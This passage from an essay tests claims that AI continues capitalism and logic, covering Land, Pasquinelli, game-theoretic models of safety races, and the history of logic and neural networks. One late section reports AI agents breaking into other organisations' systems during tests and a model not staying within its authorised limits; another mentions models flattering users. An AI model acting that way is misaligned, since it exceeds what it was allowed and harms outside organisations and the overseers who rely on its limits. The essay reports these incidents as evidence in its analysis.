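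They also found better evidence for the metaphor's effect in an experiment that left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. In 2011 the researchers had said that the effect was larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the new experiment the party difference was nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect. Patrols were chosen by 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats, a difference of about 22 percentage points.

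In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment with 115 German students and graduates and reported a successful replication. But they used a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, and they left out the quarter of participants who suggested reform and enforcement equally. When they included these participants, as the original researchers had done, the difference was no longer significant.

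A metaphor can probably shift some people's views on crime, but by much less than the first experiments suggested. Explaining a government's policy by its ministers' metaphors would be a mistake without much better evidence.

### Metaphors for AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) studied people's own metaphors for AI. Over 12 months, the researchers collected more than 12,000 responses from a nationally representative sample of Americans and sorted the metaphors into 20 common types. People generally saw AI as warm and competent. Over the year, ratings of its warmth rose by 41% and ratings of its likeness to humans rose by 34%.

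The metaphors and these perceptions together accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. That is a fairly strong relationship for a survey of attitudes, but it doesn't show that the metaphors cause the trust. Someone who has found a chatbot helpful may both trust it and call it a friend for that reason. To test whether metaphors affect trust, researchers would have to give different metaphors to randomly chosen groups, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with crime. Even that experiment wouldn't show whether the trust is justified.

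### Forecasting with several analogies

People who use an analogy to predict something often stop at the first one that supports their view. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. They relied only on Milford Haven in Britain, as the most comparable site, although it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

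Green and Armstrong tested a more careful procedure. They sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, wrote down the similarities and differences, rated each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and said which of the possible outcomes best matched what had happened in it. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast.

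| | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies | 46% | 97 |

The procedure did better in seven of the eight conflicts. It raised accuracy from 50% to 92% in the dam dispute but lowered it from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), also reports that 60% of forecasts were correct among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people didn't help.

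The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Also, 44 of the 106 "unaided" forecasts came from experts who were asked for analogies but could think of none. Green and Armstrong say these 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so including them did not exaggerate the benefit of the procedure. But the analogies group still included only experts who knew of a similar case.

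The 60% figure is even harder to interpret. Experts with several analogies and direct experience may simply know more, and the figure doesn't separate the value of a second analogy from the value of experience. In Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, the researchers later gave 60% as the accuracy of structured analogies, without mentioning that it came from a subgroup.

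Other evidence favours looking at past cases. Green and Armstrong describe a study in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought of similar tasks were less optimistic and about twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. In another of their examples, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues expected to take 18 to 30 months to prepare a school curriculum. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The project took eight years.

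### What carries over to claims about AI

Someone who expects AI to spread as print did could follow the forecasters' procedure by also listing electricity, nuclear power and the spreadsheet, and writing down what happened to each before deciding which is most like AI. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, while spreadsheets spread through offices in a few years. If he still chose print, he could explain why. The experiment on conflicts gives some reason to expect a better forecast from this procedure.

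The evidence for writing down the mapping is less direct. Gick and Holyoak showed that a closer match between two problems helps people find a solution, but they did not compare students who wrote out the correspondences with students who didn't. There is better evidence that explaining the steps before rating one's confidence reduces overconfidence, but a person can still write a detailed account of a mechanism that doesn't exist. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, therefore recommends that scientists build formal models and register their predictions before they see the data. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for much the same thing.

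None of these experiments tested a large historical claim about AI. Gick and Holyoak knew the solution to their puzzle, and Green and Armstrong knew how their conflicts had ended, so they could count correct answers. Nobody can yet check the claim that capitalism and AI are one process against a known answer, and no expert can list several earlier cases in which an economy produced machines more intelligent than people. The experiments on appeal don't count against such claims. Weisberg's participants liked the good explanations too, so someone can be attracted to a comparison for poor reasons and still be right about it.

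## The claim that AI continues capitalism

People mean at least three things when they say that AI continues capitalism. Land holds that the two are one process. Pasquinelli holds that AI grew out of the way employers organised work. Many others hold only that competition explains how companies build and use AI, whatever AI is. Someone can accept the third claim and reject Land's, so each claim needs its own test.

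### Land's argument for identity

Land rarely sets out his reasoning in order, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Commerce and industry drive each other on in a loop that keeps speeding up.
2. As the loop speeds up, it depends less and less on what anyone intends.
3. Markets produce order without a planner, as some computer systems do, so they are already a kind of intelligence.
4. Capital has no purpose except its own growth, and any advanced intelligence would come to have the same purpose.
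5. Capitalism and AI therefore tend towards the same end.

Few economists would deny that reinvested profit creates a feedback loop. If a mill owner earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, his capital doubles in about seven years, and the larger mill earns more to reinvest. Land treats growing autonomy as part of the definition of a tightening loop. But a process can amplify itself and still be controlled, as the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor is, so he would need a separate reason to think that nobody can control this one.

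In his 2014 talk, Land supports the comparison between markets and machines with research on self-organisation, including the biologist Stuart Kauffman's work on circuits wired almost at random. In a network of 100 light bulbs, each switched on or off according to the state of two others, 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are possible, but such networks often settle into a short repeating cycle. Markets resemble these networks in producing order that nobody planned. But the bulbs aren't intelligent, so unplanned order isn't enough to show that a market is.

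The step about purpose matters most, because Land's thesis is that capitalism and AI have the same purpose. On his blog *Xenosystems*, he argued against the view that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He imagined a pill that would make you far more intelligent but might change your values in ways you can't foresee. If you refuse it, he argued, you are trusting something other than intelligence to tell you what is right, and you will probably lose to people who take it. A largely sympathetic reviewer of the blog thinks this argument works against people who treat their present values as finished, since nobody knows what they want from the distant future without thinking about it. The reviewer doubts that it rules out a machine with a fixed goal, such as the paperclip maximizer.

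Lê connects Land's view with a more modest idea from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources and abilities. This is plausible, but it concerns means rather than goals. Two people may both save as much as they can for thirty years, one to buy a yacht and the other to build a church. Someone who saw only their bank statements might think they wanted the same thing. Even if capital and AI both accumulate power, that power could serve different goals, or serve a goal in one case and none in the other.

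Land also suggests that the outcome shapes what comes before it. d'Ancona quotes from his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", in which Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future. According to Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Land thinks that "Capital-AI" already exerts pressure on the present by selecting the paths through which it will emerge. A more ordinary explanation is that investors act on what they expect. In the 1840s British investors expected a country covered in railways, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line. About a third of it was never built, but those lines also attracted money, which could not have been the effect of a future railway.

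Tyler's main complaint is that Land turns a historical tendency into a principle about what exists, and so overlooks labour, law, colonial violence and class conflict. A reader of The Dangerous Maybe corrects Land more sympathetically, arguing that forces in and around capitalism push towards something like AI, but that AI was not hidden inside capitalism from the start and its arrival may change what capitalism is. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI and capitalism are identical, because one can look for the forces and ask how strong they are.

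### What it means to call a market intelligent

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how people cope when tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A price therefore summarises a great deal of scattered information, and almost everyone who has read Hayek accepts this. If Land means only this by "the market is intelligent", he is restating Hayek's point in more exciting language.

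On *Xenosystems*, Land described intelligence as the production of local order by a system that corrects its behaviour according to the results. But even a refrigerator meets this definition, because it reduces disorder inside the box and its thermostat turns the motor on when the temperature rises too high. The blog's reviewer likewise thinks that such feedback is necessary for high intelligence but not sufficient.

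Lê gives a better reason to go beyond Hayek's point about prices. Competing firms try out different technologies, and their costs and profits show which ones work. In 1900 Americans could buy steam, electric and petrol cars. Petrol cars won within about twenty years, without anyone needing to know in advance that they would. Markets therefore search for technologies that work, much as natural selection searches, as well as summarising information in prices. A market of Kelly bettors can even update like Bayes' rule, but only under strict conditions. Markets search for whatever buyers will pay for. Exhaust fumes harm people who had no part in the sale, so carmakers did little about them until governments set limits.

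The economists Land admires most disagree about whether the market is autonomous. Lê points out that Hayek described a self-organising system, whereas Ludwig von Mises denied that the market is an autonomous machine and attributed everything that happens in it to the decisions of individual people.

The best evidence against Mises might be cases where competition produces something that none of the competitors wants. American cigarette companies used to spend heavily on television commercials, largely because their rivals did. When Congress banned the commercials from 1971, the companies saved the money and their profits rose. Each company's choice to advertise had made sense given what the others were doing, and that is enough to explain why they all advertised even though they would have been better off without the commercials. It also explains why a rule that applied to all of them could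 end the commercials, which we would not learn from being told that "the market" wanted them.

### Whether "capital wants" rules anything out

The art journal e-flux quotes Land as writing that "Capitalism has no external limit" and says that he makes capitalism the ultimate agent of history. Taken literally, this rules out many things, such as a government stopping capitalism from outside. Yet Land told Lê that the Chinese had been "stupendously good" at stopping capitalism. He also admitted that he had earlier despaired when Western politics seemed to be destroying capitalism.

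Land and Lê try to reconcile these views by comparing capitalism to God's plan in Calvinist theology. Lê says the outcome is fixed and politics can only speed it up or slow it down. Land agrees, but adds that Calvinists never worked out how human choice fits into God's plan. Neither gives a date for the outcome, so they can treat growth in capitalism as progress towards it and decline as a delay, and nothing that happens can count as evidence against their claim.

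Land's claim that capitalism depends on coordination problems, or the failure of rivals to agree, does rule something out. In northern Italy, technicians and military engineers could take an invention from one city-state to the next, and a city that turned it down risked losing to a neighbour that didn't. He infers that if China dominated the world and had no rivals left, its government would bring capitalism back under control. Land would be wrong if a single power ruled for a century and the loop of commerce and industry kept speeding up.

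Land's claim that capitalism depends on rivalry fits badly with his thesis about AI. If one AI system got so far ahead that it had no competitors left, capitalism would have ended by this account, but it would have triumphed if capital is whatever feeds acceleration, as Land also says. He would have to give up one of the two accounts to tell us which outcome to expect. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian article on his philosophy, similarly finds that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but runs into contradictions, which give good reason to doubt that capital is breaking away from human beings.

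### From the division of labour to AI

Pasquinelli's claim is easier to check, because it is largely about who copied what from whom. Employers divide work into simple tasks, and inventors build machines to do them. Dividing the work also lets employers measure it, which helps in designing the next machines. In his view, AI is the latest result of this process and draws on the cooperation of society as a whole rather than a single workshop.

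The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why dividing work saves money. Suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours that need a skilled worker at $50 an hour and eight that anyone could do for $15 an hour. If the skilled worker does the whole job, it costs $500. If the skilled worker does only the two skilled hours and someone else does the rest, it costs 2 × $50 + 8 × $15, or $220.

Gaspard de Prony had already divided up arithmetic in this way to produce mathematical tables for the French government. He had a few mathematicians choose the formulas and dozens of clerks do the sums. A clerk who could only add could still extend a table of squares. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time, so the next difference is 9 and the next square is 25. Babbage then designed his Difference Engine to replace the clerks. Evidence of descent is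 rarely stronger than this, because Babbage knew of de Prony's method and the gears were to do the same additions as the clerks.

The later links are weaker. Pasquinelli says that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who built an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, took some of its mathematics from intelligence testing. A tester can treat each person as a point in a space with one dimension per test, and the perceptron treats an image similarly, with one dimension per light sensor. If Pasquinelli is right, a technique did pass from intelligence testing to neural networks. But astronomers and farmers' advisers used statistics too, and people can use a technique without sharing the purposes of everyone who used it before them.

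In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli relied mostly on the division of labour. His 2025 lecture sorts theories of automation into four groups, which he wants to combine. He also says that a theory of automation should be a causal model of why automation takes one form rather than another, which is a demanding standard. For each theory, the last column below gives what we would expect if it were the whole explanation.

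| Theory | What drives automation | Example | Where AI should arrive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Conflict between workers and employers | Machines that employers used to defeat strikes | Where workers resist most |
| Labour | The division of work into tasks | The Difference Engine | Where work is already in simple steps |
| Metric | Ways of measuring work | Intelligence tests and the perceptron | Where results are easiest to score |
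| Value | The pursuit of profit | Steam mills that replaced water mills | Where it saves or earns the most |

Computer programming is a discriminating case. It was one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well. Programmers seldom strike, and nobody had reduced their work to steps as simple as those of de Prony's clerks. But they earn high salaries, and a computer can often check automatically whether a program passes its tests. The metric and value theories therefore do better here than the other two. (One could also mention the huge amount of code on the Internet, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four.)

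The labour theory fits an older kind of AI much better. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists, such as doctors, and writing down the rules they followed. Expert systems fell out of favour from the late 1980s, and researchers turned increasingly to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. Language models, which came much later, also work this way, and nobody gives them a list of the steps in writing a letter. Pasquinelli answers that machine learning automates the labour theory itself, because the machine now finds the patterns that managers once had to find. This is an interesting description of the change, but according to the theory, people's division of the work shapes the machine's design, and he counts a machine designed without it as further support.

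He makes the theory even harder to refute by calling all knowledge "a division of labour at large, a configuration of relations". Every machine contains some configuration of relations, so any machine would fit the theory. His narrower evidence about image recognition is better. Developers relied on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform played a big part in producing it, for small payments per task. AI therefore depended on a new division of labour for its data, whether or not its design copied one.

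### Reading *Capital* as a book about AI

A mapping as loose as "a configuration of relations" lets one read Marx's *Capital* (1867) as a book about AI from beginning to end, but it works nearly as well on a cookbook. Marx describes capital as dead labour that, like a vampire, lives by sucking living labour, and this can be read as a model trained on human writing. His factories that run through the night become data centres, and his employers who try to lengthen the working day become developers who try to get their systems to work for longer without a break. These matches make the reader feel that Marx foresaw AI. In the cookbook, the ingredients are the data, the oven is the data centre, the taster who asks for more salt is the human rater, and the chapter on leftovers is about training models on the output of other models.

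To judge whether a passage about capitalism also applies to AI, we have to ask why the relation it describes holds in the original. Pasquinelli uses a passage in which Marx says that manufacture creates a fixed ratio between groups of workers. In Marx's example of a type foundry, a founder could cast 2,000 pieces of type an hour, a breaker could break apart 4,000, and a polisher could polish 8,000. The foundry therefore needed four founders and two breakers for each polisher to keep everyone busy. If the founders doubled their speed, two founders would be enough.

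Pasquinelli extends this to AI by looking at the ratio between how many adjustable numbers a model has and the size of its training data. This ratio has little in common with Marx's beyond the name, because the reason for Marx's ratio doesn't apply to it. No part of the model stands idle if the ratio changes, and developers can train a model of the same size on ten times as much text if they are willing to pay for it.

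Pasquinelli does something similar with Marx's rate of profit, which is surplus value (roughly, what workers produce beyond their wages) divided by total spending on wages, machinery and materials. Suppose a company spends 100 on machinery and materials and 100 on wages, and makes a surplus of 100. Its rate of profit is 100/200, or 50%. It then replaces half its workers with AI, which raises spending on machinery and materials to 150 and cuts both wages and surplus to 50, so the rate falls to 25%. If it later hires new workers and both wages and surplus return to 100, while its other spending stays at 150, the rate recovers to 40%. Pasquinelli adds that the rate will fall again once AI has saturated the market, and concludes that the formula describes a cycle rather than a fall. He may be right, but unless he says when the rate will rise or fall, his account can fit almost any series of profit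 rates.

### Competition as the explanation

The claim about incentives requires far fewer assumptions. Companies gain customers and investors by offering better systems sooner, and safety work can delay a release. A company that waits alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, so we should expect competing companies to take less care than they would if they could all agree to wait. This argument would apply equally well to aircraft or medicines, and it does not establish whether AI is a form of capital.

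For example, suppose two equal rivals each discover a safety problem that would take two months to fix. If both wait to fix it, each earns 10. If only one waits, it earns 4 and the other earns 12. If neither waits, each earns 7. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by going ahead (12 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), although both would earn more if both waited than if neither did.

Suppose that releasing the faulty system also costs a company 5 in lawsuits and lost customers. If its rival waits, the company now earns 7 by going ahead and 10 by waiting; if its rival goes ahead, it earns 2 by going ahead and 4 by waiting. Both companies should therefore wait, even without an agreement. The theory can predict haste or caution depending on the figures, so it explains the companies' behavior only if we can estimate the figures without first looking at what they did.

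In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) suggest being more precise about which problems come from the technology and which come from the incentives around it. They quote Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", and warn that people easily confuse the two kinds of problem. An AI system mixing up facts is a problem with the technology, for example, while who pays for its electricity is a question about incentives. They also imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. She could use that time to listen to her patients, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. The technology can't explain the difference, because the assistant is the same in both cases.

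The claim that AI continues capitalism can be tested by checking whether profit incentives explain AI's effects. Researchers could give the same assistant to clinics that keep the profits from seeing more patients and to clinics on a fixed budget, then compare how long appointments last. Finding that appointments become shorter only at the clinics that profit from it would be good evidence that incentives cause the change, while finding the same change at both kinds of clinic would not. Researchers could also keep the clinics the same and change the assistant, to measure the assistant's own effect.

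Flattery by AI models is harder to classify. Schneier and Sanders call it a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please their users. The reason may be profit, or it may be that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A public body that trained a model on such ratings could also end up with one that flatters. Testing whether profit is the reason would require comparing public and commercial models trained on the same kind of ratings.

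### Four hard cases

States and universities paid for much of the research that led to AI. The British government spent over £17,000 on Babbage's engine, and the US Navy funded the perceptron. Pasquinelli leaves out theories that treat the state as the main driver of innovation, for reasons of space, though he acknowledges that bureaucracies and armies played a part. These cases are compatible with his claim that AI descends from the division of labour, since governments divide labour too, as de Prony's did. But profit explains the companies of the 2020s much better than it explains the decades when neural networks could do very little and few people expected to make money from them.

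AI research also went on under central planning. In 1974 the Soviet program Kaissa won the first world computer chess championship. Its programmers didn't work for a company that had to compete for customers. Land might reply that the Soviet Union was competing with the United States, and that such rivalry feeds capital. But if the Soviet state was part of capital, the word no longer has the meaning that Land's readers or the Soviet government would give it.

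Present-day China is a less clear test, because its technology companies do compete. Schneier and Sanders credit China's different political and economic system with producing smaller, cheaper models that their developers give away. But the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, and a shortage of chips would encourage any developer to economise. A better test would be what Chinese companies build when they have as many chips as they want.

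A profit-seeking company that has fallen behind may give away a model that was expensive to train, either to undercut the leader's prices or to attract programmers to its other products. This is a good explanation if we use it to make predictions in advance, for instance that companies will stop releasing their best models openly once they take the lead. If we cite profit whenever a company gives its model away and also whenever it charges, we have explained nothing. Profit explains still less about Apertus, a model that Swiss universities, funding agencies and supercomputing centres built as a public good, with licensed data and hydropower. Apertus shows that people can build a language model without seeking profit, but not that public institutions would have built the most capable models, or built them as quickly.

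Finally, capitalism existed long before AI. By Land's own account, it began in the Italian city-states, centuries before the first computer. This doesn't undermine the claims about descent and incentives, because people couldn't compete to build AI before computers existed. But it is a serious problem for the claim that capitalism and AI are identical. If there was capitalism without AI in Renaissance Italy, and AI research without capitalism in Moscow, the two can't be one process in the usual meaning of the words. Capitalism may still have made AI arrive much sooner.

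### The changed pledge and the pauses of 2026

AI companies' actions in 2026 bear on all three claims. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,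 WSJ reports* that in September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Land wrote in his introduction to accelerationism that "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." Anthropic's change of policy fits this view, but the pauses do not, because people at both companies noticed a danger and stopped some of the work within weeks. The pauses refute the claim that nobody can interrupt the process at all. They are weaker evidence against the claim that nobody can interrupt it for long, because the training pauses in August were short and partial. Land could also call the pauses containment, as he did with political limits on capitalism, but then he should say how long a pause would have to last to change his mind.

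Pasquinelli's theory of descent gave no reason to expect the pauses or the changed pledge, because a machine can come from the division of labour whether or not its makers later stop to repair it. He also considers workers' resistance a major force in automation, but it doesn't seem to have caused the pauses.

Pasquinelli did make a different prediction that we can check. In November 2025 he said that language models were increasingly struggling because of "model collapse", the decline that can follow when developers train models on the output of other models. This can happen. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that a word makes up one in a thousand words of human writing. If the model writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a new model trained only on that text would never use it. But the word survives if developers keep human writing in the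 training data. The leading models also kept improving, so Pasquinelli was wrong that a decline was already under way, though he may still be right about a later one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, gave the best model a score of 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026.

The claim about incentives held up best, though not in every form. Someone who thought that competition makes companies reluctant to wait alone could have predicted Anthropic's new condition about its lead. The stronger claim, that competition makes waiting alone impossible, was wrong, because OpenAI stopped even though no law or binding agreement required its rivals to do the same. Schneier and Sanders came close to this stronger claim in August, when they cited China's progress as evidence that pledges to scale back deployment are futile.

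The break-in at Hugging Face had made carelessness more expensive, so the pauses also fit the version of the example in which a faulty release costs a company 5. But nobody had published that figure in July, and managers may have paused because they feared what their systems could do, rather than because they had calculated the cost. If companies also pause over dangers that outsiders would never hear of, fear of lawsuits and lost customers can't be the whole reason. One could also record each company's lead before the next incident, then see whether companies that are further ahead pause for longer.

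## The claim that AI continues logic

Competition helps explain why companies hurry to build AI, but not how a machine could reason. People who trace AI back to formal logic answer that reasoning follows rules, that logicians wrote those rules down, and that engineers built machines to apply them. This is largely right as history, but it explains much less about language models than about the programs that came before them.

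### From Leibniz to McCarthy

Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle disagreements with his notation and calculus, by picking up their pens and saying "Let us calculate." Boole supplied rules for classes and simple statements, but his algebra could not properly handle statements that mix "every" and "some", such as "everyone has a mother", which is true, and "someone is everyone's mother", which is false. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a notation that distinguishes the two. In modern terms, the first begins "for every x there is a y" and the second "there is a y such that for every x". Frege also stated his rules so exactly that a person could check a proof from the shapes of the symbols alone.

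In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any statement follows by logic. To answer them, Alan Turing first had to define what counts as a mechanical procedure. In 1936 he analysed what a clerk does when calculating on paper, and described a machine that likewise reads a symbol, writes another and moves to the next square on a tape. He also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other such machine if its tape holds a description of that machine.

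Turing then proved that no machine can answer certain questions. Suppose a program could determine whether any program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's text, uses the first to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. We can restate whether a machine stops as a question about what follows by logic, so the procedure Hilbert and Ackermann wanted can't exist either.

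In *The Universal Computer*, Davis tells the history of the computer through these logicians. According to Johnson's (2002) review, the book argues that the engineers built a universal Turing machine, but the revolutionary part was the idea of such a machine. Times Higher Education's *A digital drama of logical and tragic lives* (2001) contrasts this with histories that give more credit to John von Neumann, or to J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. The evidence for Davis's argument is good in the case of von Neumann, who knew Turing's work before he drafted an influential computer design in 1945. It is weaker for Eckert and Mauchly's ENIAC, which they designed to calculate artillery tables and which owed little to logicians. Pasquinelli's line of descent from the division of labour can also be correct, since a machine can have several origins and the clerk Turing described did work similar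 to that of de Prony's clerks.

Logic also led directly to AI research. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. The program often worked backwards. To prove B when it already had "A implies B", it tried to prove A. It used rules of thumb to decide what to try next.

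John McCarthy, who had introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, proposed a program that would store all its information as sentences of logic. In his example, the sentences state that he is at his desk, that his desk and car are at home, and that his home and the airport are in the same county. They also state that he can walk around his home and drive around the county. From these, the program deduces that he should walk to his car and drive to the airport.

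Davis's history mainly supports the claim that the computer descends from logic. Wilders (2012), reviewing the centenary edition, writes that the question of computer intelligence comes up in a final chapter. Any descent from logic through the computer applies equally to all software, not only to AI.

### Dreyfus on what AI inherited

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that AI had descended from the tradition of Leibniz, but thought this was its flaw. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers had inherited a rationalist picture of the mind, in which all understanding consists of explicit facts and rules. He thought that most of what people know is skill, and that a rule needs further rules about when it applies. For example, a driver with the rule "stop for pedestrians" would need an exception for when a pedestrian waves her on, and then another rule for telling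 that wave from a greeting.

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a related difficulty, now known as the frame problem. A program that reasons about driving to the airport also has to be told that driving doesn't repaint the car or move the desk. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, it might need 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found much shorter ways to write these, but someone still had to supply the common-sense facts.

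Dreyfus thought that early AI failed because of its picture of the mind, but the reason may also have been that computers were too slow. The neural networks of the 1960s, which had no explicit rules about their subject, could do very little too. We can distinguish the two explanations by looking at what happened to hand-written rules when computers became faster. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff eventually entered millions of common-sense statements by hand. Computers became vastly faster over the following decades, yet Cyc never acquired the broad competence that language models later got from examples, which supports Dreyfus's explanation.

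His own view of the mind has held up less well. In a new edition published in 1992, he doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject. Explicit methods also worked very well in some narrow fields. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, mainly by searching millions of positions and scoring them by rules.

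### Three claims about logic

"AI is logic" could mean that every digital computer runs on Boolean operations, which is true. To add two binary digits, for example, a circuit writes 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and carries 1 if both are. A language model and a payroll program both consist of a huge number of such operations, so the operations can't explain why only the language model can discuss philosophy. A neural network also doesn't have to use Boolean operations. Engineers have built chips that multiply by passing a current through a resistor and add by joining wires, and small networks give nearly the same answers on these chips as on digital ones.

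A second, much more substantial claim is that intelligent behaviour consists in applying explicit rules to symbols. Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that a system that does this is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Language models are the main counterexample to the claim that such a system is necessary. An expert system for diagnosing infections contains rules about bacteria that a doctor can read, correct or delete. A language model can also write about bacteria, but nobody wrote such rules for it, and it has no line of code about bacteria to delete.

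A defender could reply that a language model does follow explicit rules for multiplying and adding its billions of numbers. But these rules are about numbers, and they would be the same whatever the model had learned. If they are enough to make something a system of explicit rules, the claim also covers the payroll program. The defender could instead say that training has produced, inside the model, something equivalent to rules about bacteria. That may be true of some abilities, but showing it requires examining the model's internal workings.

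The third claim is that good reasoning approximates an ideal logic of uncertainty. Ordinary logic covers what must be true. Even if rain always wets the street, we can't deduce from a wet street that it rained. But a wet street does make rain more likely. If the chance of rain was 30% before we saw the street, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to raise it, given how often the street is wet on dry days.

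In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that anyone who reasons consistently about uncertain statements has to use the rules of probability. He assumed that a single number expresses how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. He also assumed that two correct ways of working out the same plausibility must agree. With some technical conditions, it follows that we can rescale the numbers so that they obey the laws of probability. Without those conditions the result can fail, as Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 with a counterexample that uses a finite number of statements. The physicist Edwin Jaynes built on Cox's work to treat probability as extended logic, with ordinary logic as the special case in which every statement has a probability of 0 or 1.

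People who think that a single number can't express ignorance reject Cox's first assumption. His theorem also doesn't supply the 30% we started with. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff suggested a way to set such starting probabilities. His method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. The method then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs that fit.

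Solomonoff proved that this works well if a computable process, which may involve chance, generates the data. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. But the weights depend on the programming language. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol and, as Turing showed, there is no general way to identify them.

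Cox and Solomonoff therefore give us a standard for reasoning, not a mechanism. When people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, psychologists conclude that the people are mistaken and don't revise probability theory. Since the standard still holds when reasoners violate it, we can't use it alone to predict what a machine will do. Training does push language models towards this standard in one respect, since a model gets the best average score on predicting text if its probabilities match the real frequencies. But someone can set accurate odds on horses without having heard of Bayes, and a model's good predictions likewise don't show that it weighs up programs as Solomonoff described.

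### Neural networks began as logic

Neural networks complicate the contrast between logic and learning. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced them in 1943 in "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". Each of their simplified nerve cells either fires or doesn't. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs do, so it computes "A and B". With a threshold of one, it computes "A or B". An inhibitory input, which prevents the cell from firing, provides "not". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells can compute any expression built from "and", "or" and "not". Von Neumann cited their paper in his 1945 computer design, so the logical theory of neurons also influenced ordinary computers.

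But their networks did not learn, and later researchers took training methods largely from statistics and control theory. In the early 1960s, for instance, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson improved flight paths by working backwards from the end of a flight to find how each earlier adjustment affected the result. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate slopes for gradient descent, similarly works backwards through a network.

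To use such methods, researchers had to give up the all-or-nothing firing that had made the cells logical. Suppose a cell fires when its inputs total at least 1.5, and two active inputs each contribute 1. If one contribution rises to 1.1, the cell still fires, so its output doesn't show whether the change helped. With a smooth cell, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1, the same change might raise the output from 0.62 to 0.65. A training program can then calculate a slope and adjust the contribution. Today's networks descend from a logical calculus, but the calculus doesn't explain how they acquired their abilities.

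### Proofs that a program can check

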